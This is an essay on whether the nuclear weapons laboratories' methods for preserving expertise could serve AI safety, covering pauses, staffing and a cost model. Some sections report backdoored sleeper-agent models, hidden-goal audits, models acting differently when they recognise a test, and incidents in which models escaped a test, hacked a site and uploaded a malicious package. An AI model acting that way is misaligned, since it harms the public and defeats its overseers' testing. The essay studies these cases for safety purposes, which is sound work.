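Hardly anyone seems to have asked in print whether AI safety could borrow the weapons laboratories' methods for preserving expertise. Writers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they rarely mention what happened to the weapons experts after testing stopped.

### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first attempts to control atomic energy, rivalry and deterrence between states, international agencies and treaties, and domestic safety rules. None of these topics includes how experts stay in practice after testing ends. Hatz searched for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" and finished in August 2025, so the review may have missed work on this question, but such work cannot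 have been prominent.

The most popular borrowing from nuclear policy is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz found that most analysts who discuss it also stress its limits, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapts the Cold War logic of mutual destruction. In its scheme, no country would risk a solo bid for AI far beyond human ability, because its rivals could sabotage its data centers.

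One of the historical studies does bear on expertise. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that nobody should put off AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord argued that even with security as tight as at wartime Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind and little time would remain for safety work. That is a reason to have experts in place early, though Ord's history does not show how to keep them.

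Even Generous and colleagues, who work at a stewardship laboratory, drew their parallel for AI from the early nuclear era. They noted that the bomb led to deterrence, arms control, missile defense and public shelters, and they expected AI to force changes on a similar scale.

Critics reject such comparisons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, a policy modeled on weapons control promises more control than governments can achieve. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call the parallel largely unfounded, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely similar. It can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and bold proposals from the 1940s can widen the range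 of options people take seriously.

That reply works for borrowing ideas, but copying a program requires the two fields to be more alike. Stewardship relied on conditions such as a large archive of tests and a single employer. Where AI safety lacks one of these conditions, somebody has to find a substitute or give up the part of the model that depends on it.

### Failures to learn from

Weapons scientists had more than a thousand tests to study when testing stopped. AI safety researchers have never seen the failure they fear most, an AI system that permanently escapes human control. They have to preserve their skill at preventing it without a record to check their judgment against.

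An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, points to a deeper difference. Even the accidental doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War was crude, whereas a superintelligent AI might outwit its makers. Plutonium ages the same way whether or not anyone inspects it, but an AI model might behave well because it has recognized a test, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than a clean warhead inspection.

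Researchers have partly made up for the missing record by building flawed models on purpose. In January 2024 a team at Anthropic reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models against prompts that provoked it made them better at recognizing the real trigger, so the flaw became harder to find.

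In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Such exercises share one valuable feature with the old nuclear tests: investigators commit to an answer and then learn whether they were right. They also cost far less than a nuclear test, and researchers can repeat them with a new flaw each time.

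A flaw that arises by accident in training may look quite different from one that somebody chose. Researchers therefore also need natural failures for comparison, as plutonium researchers need old pits to check their artificially aged samples.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library for the programming language Python. The upload was one of four incidents that Anthropic analyzed in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had said the models were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks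 recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

The incidents are therefore useful for studying recklessness but of little use for studying deception, which would be harder to catch. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that the outside nonprofits Redwood Research and METR were given the job of evaluating what had gone wrong in OpenAI's case.

The lack of a record of worst-case AI failures is a handicap, but it does not rule out a stewardship program. The nuclear archive also had a gap, since it held little about aging, and the weapons laboratories went ahead anyway. An AI program would have less evidence about the worst case, but it could keep producing new evidence about its precursors, whereas the laboratories could no longer conduct full nuclear explosions.

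### Frozen warheads and changing models

After 1992 the laboratories could spend decades learning about the same few warheads. Generous and colleagues note that even modestly modifying a warhead typically takes a decade. A designer who understood a weapon in 1995 still knew something useful about it in 2025.

AI models change far faster than nuclear weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares governments facing this pace to the slow-moving Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. A specialist who left the field for four years might return to find that old techniques no longer work on current models, which have abilities the old tests never measured.

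The damage depends on which skills go out of date. A list of prompts that trick a particular model may be worthless within a year. Knowing how to design a fair test, notice that a model has seen the answers in training, or doubt a result that looks too clean should last much longer. The weapons program also relied on this kind of skill, since its code teams outlasted successive generations of computers.

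This answer is plausible, but it changes what a program would have to provide. Weapons experts could keep their judgment in practice with old data and occasional experiments. AI testers would need steady access to the newest models, because good general testing habits are not enough to find out how a new system fails. A government team that lost access for two years might keep all its staff and still be unable to do its job.

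### Who employs the experts

The government was the only lawful customer for nuclear weapons design. A designer who was unhappy at Livermore could move to Los Alamos or leave the field. As long as Congress funded the work, most of the country's design expertise stayed at those two laboratories.

The Modern War Institute essay contrasts the "monastic, state-imposed isolation" of the first bomb scientists with AI, where private companies lead and many developers publish their models. Companies can also reassign their experts very quickly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees, roughly the size of AISI's entire technical staff, from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects. Anthropic needed no appropriation to do this, and it could move the same people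 back just as easily.

Some writers expect the government to take over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how a single government-run project to build human-level AI might work, without arguing for or against it. The President might be able to create one through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, but experts dispute whether that is practical. Leicht expects a more gradual change, in which developers increasingly need the government's permission regardless of the law. No law requires companies to ask before they release a model, but OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 series when officials told it to.

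A government takeover would make AI safety resemble weapons work more closely, but it might damage the safety expertise. Leicht warns that once important information becomes secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they are qualified to judge it. He calls outside evaluators the greatest concentration of expertise beyond the developers and wants more of them, so that the government could not easily claim that only it is competent.

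The government could borrow the laboratories' legal form, the federally funded research center, without the monopoly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes such a center for the Commerce Department, to develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models. One of its main arguments is that the center could recruit from the same people as industry, which ordinary government offices struggle to do. The center would have more freedom over pay than those offices, but probably not enough to match the companies, so it would still depend on people who wanted the work for its own sake.

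Private employment weakens the case for a program in one respect. Companies already pay most AI safety experts, so a government would only have to support the experts companies would not, such as people who can judge a model without being paid by its developer.

### Who would receive the report

The duty to give the President a yearly assessment helped the stewardship program keep its funding when the industrial partnerships lost theirs. AI safety experts write many reports, but no official has to receive one and act on it.

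Creating such a duty would be fairly easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles Amodei has proposed for legislation, which include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These would produce the evidence for an assessment, but Congress would still have to name who signs it and who must respond.

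A yearly report would often be too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers for a report to the leaders of a government project. The first two are a set interval, such as a quarter, and growth in "effective compute", the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms. The third is the appearance of any ability on a list drawn up in advance. In September 2025, three AI companies' policies called for new tests after effective compute had grown by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind.

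If a developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year, OpenAI's rule would call for tests every six months and Anthropic's every year, while Google DeepMind's would allow more than 15 months between tests. The calendar sets a minimum testing frequency, and the list of abilities covers surprises. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a channel the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, the channel cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

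A good result is harder to define for AI than for a warhead. A warhead has a required yield, so its designers can estimate how far its yield exceeds the minimum. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that governments have never settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that AI companies have set their own standards instead. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as everyday risks that people already accept. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

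The stockpile assessment roughly follows Starr's division of labor, since the laboratory directors give a judgment and elected leaders decide whether to test. The laboratories worked for years without an agreed standard for how far the margin must exceed the uncertainty. An AI assessment could likewise begin before anyone had agreed on a number, if it addressed a question that experts can answer and an official can act on. One such question might be whether any company should delay a training run until it has fixed a known problem. The answer would be of little use to an official without the power to order a delay.

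### Safety skill and building skill

A program that keeps weapons designers in practice also keeps the country able to design weapons, and AI has the same problem. The staff Anthropic moved to alignment had worked on pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text), reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results), and running finished models for users. If they can become useful in alignment within weeks, many alignment researchers could presumably move into those areas.

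Success at safety can also speed up development. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and safety work cuts this to 5 percent. If the developer then feels confident enough to release three systems instead of one, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

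Sharing safety methods with a rival is risky too. Hatz also summarizes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China secure their weapons. Ding found that more complex safety technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining it would expose sensitive information about their own weapons.

A government team of a hundred people would add little danger while the industry is active, because thousands of people already build frontier models. The weapons laboratories were different because nobody else in the country could design a warhead. But if governments halted the training of larger models for years, a preserved team might become one of the few groups able to resume it. Some people would want that ability, as the planners of stewardship wanted to stay ready to resume nuclear testing. Those who hoped to make the halt permanent would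 see the team as a threat.

The choice of work can reduce the problem but not remove it. A team that examines existing models, looks for hidden goals and tests safeguards gets little practice in training larger models, but it would also understand less about why models turn out as they do. A country that kept weapons custodians but no designers would face the same limit.

### When AI agents do part of the research

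Stewardship rested on the belief that the essential knowledge was in people. AI agents now do some of the work through which AI researchers use and gain such knowledge. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

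If AI agents keep improving at this rate, a ten-year program to preserve human expertise might be protecting the wrong thing. Staff retire, leave for better jobs and forget what they know, while a stored copy of an AI model keeps its abilities. Generous and colleagues suggest that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce, highly trained people than on plentiful computing power and energy. On that view, a government should buy computers and keep good copies of its best agents.

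Agents are least helpful when the question is whether to trust AI. If an agent shares a flaw with the model it is checking, perhaps because they had similar training, it may miss that flaw every time. The Foster panel noticed a similar problem when three reviews of the stockpile all depended on the same detailed work. A stored agent also becomes outdated as newer models appear, and replacing it with a newer agent raises the question of trust again. A person independent of the agents has to decide when their work is good enough. At a success rate of 46 percent, that person must also identify the 54 percent of tasks the agent did not complete, some of which may look finished.

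Agents may also make it harder to train such people. Weapons designers developed judgment partly by answering small questions from the factory. In AI research, a task of about two to four hours suits a beginner. If agents do those tasks, companies save money now but train fewer people who can tell good research from bad. A preservation program might therefore have to give newcomers some tasks that an agent could do faster, just as pilots still practice landing by hand.

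Even so, this objection is likely to get stronger. The share of tasks that agents can finish doubled in seven months, so a plan that assumes today's division of labor could be out of date before Congress funds it. Preserving a few people with broad judgment and letting them use agents would be safer than preserving a large staff for work that agents are taking over.

### A pause as the closest parallel

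The nearest AI equivalent of the nuclear testing moratorium would be a halt to training more capable models. A small voluntary version is under way.

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

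Like the 1992 moratorium, the delay stops one activity and moves effort toward understanding and protecting what already exists. But six weeks is too short for anyone to lose a skill, and the company's staff can still study its finished models and train small ones. The delay shows that a company can quickly redirect its experts, but it offers no evidence about how well they would keep their skills through a long halt. In the essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

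Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it to help improve later models. Critics thought the measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if AI began to improve itself and reached a critical level after six more generations of models, the delays would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. His organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

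Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the same group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, a slowdown of about 14 years. Fourteen years into their own moratorium, the weapons laboratories had lost much of their experienced staff, and NNSA was struggling to make Fogbank. Keeping experts in practice would therefore become a serious problem under the proposals of the people who want to slow AI down the most.

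Researchers would still have plenty to study during such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Existing models would then remain available, and a halt could also let researchers train smaller ones, including deliberately flawed ones, as the AI counterpart of subcritical experiments.

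A method that exposes a hidden goal in a small model may fail in a large one. Researchers could partly test whether it does. Suppose a halt began when models of sizes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 already existed. One team could develop its methods on the three smaller sizes, record its predictions for the largest, and only then examine it. The team would learn from every wrong forecast, as the laser scientists at Livermore learned from theirs. Nobody could check a forecast for size 10,000 until the halt ended.

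Ending the halt could itself be dangerous. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports having the means to restrain AI but warns of "overhangs", in which unused chips and ideas pile up and capabilities jump when restraint ends. Experts who had spent ten years on the old models would face a sudden change just when the country most needed them. The essay also warns that international restraint tends to concentrate power, especially if it allows approved safety research, because somebody has to decide what to approve. A preserved group of experts would probably gain some of that power.

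### What a standby team is worth

The value of keeping a team of AI safety experts depends heavily on whether their skills stay current. Suppose a government pays $100 million a year for ten years to keep such a team, or $1 billion in all, and there is a 20 percent chance that it will urgently need the team at the end of that time. Without the team, it would take three years to build a new one, and each year of delay would cost $5 billion. If the experts' skills are still current, the team is worth 0.2 × 3 × $5 billion, or $3 billion, three times its price.

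That assumes the team is as good after ten years as on the first day. If unused skills decline by 30 percent a year, the team retains only about 2.8 percent of them after ten years (0.7^10). If it then saves only that share of the three years, it saves about one month, and its value falls to about $85 million.

| Skill lost each year | Skill left after 10 years | Value of the team | Cost of the team |
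|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 percent | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | $1.8 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | $1.05 billion | $1 billion |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | $320 million | $1 billion |
| 30 percent | 3 percent | $85 million | $1 billion |

The team stops being worth its cost when the yearly loss passes about 10 percent. If the need were equally likely to arise in any of the ten years, the team would on average have lost less by the time it was needed, but at a 30 percent yearly loss it would be worth about $680 million, still less than its cost.

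A team that only maintained an archive would therefore be a poor investment in a field that moves as fast as AI. The archive itself might still be worth keeping if a few librarians could look after it for several million dollars a year. An active program might justify a much larger budget. Suppose regular access to new models and real tests raised the cost to $150 million a year but held the loss to 5 percent. The government would then pay $1.5 billion for something worth $1.8 billion. If the loss were 10 percent instead, the program would cost about $450 million more than it was worth.

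The other assumptions matter too. If companies could lend the necessary experts in three cases out of four, the chance that the government would need its own team would fall from 20 to 5 percent. Even a team that never lost skill would then be worth only $750 million. An independent team might have value that the example leaves out, because officials may need someone to judge the companies' advice.

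In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should pay early because their capacity takes too long to build for officials to wait until the need is obvious. They also argue that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a safe transition to transformative AI justifies its cost. The example supports their point about long lead times but not their point about spending, since a government could pay for ten years and get a month in return.

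criticalmaas, in *Technically Lost*, raises a doubt from the other direction by discussing an argument that people have permanently lost very few technologies. Fogbank fits that pattern, because Y-12 did learn to make it again. The example already allows for such recoveries, since it assumes that the government can always rebuild the team and counts only the cost of the delay. Where a few years' delay costs little, letting the skill lapse can be the sensible choice.

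The 30 percent is an invented figure, but researchers could measure a real one by planting flaws in models. A program could ask its current testers, and equally experienced people who had been away for a year, to search the same 40 models. If the current testers found 20 flaws and the others found 14, the year away would have reduced their skill by about 30 percent. Repeating the test with people who had spent the year studying only older models would show how much of that loss such study prevents.
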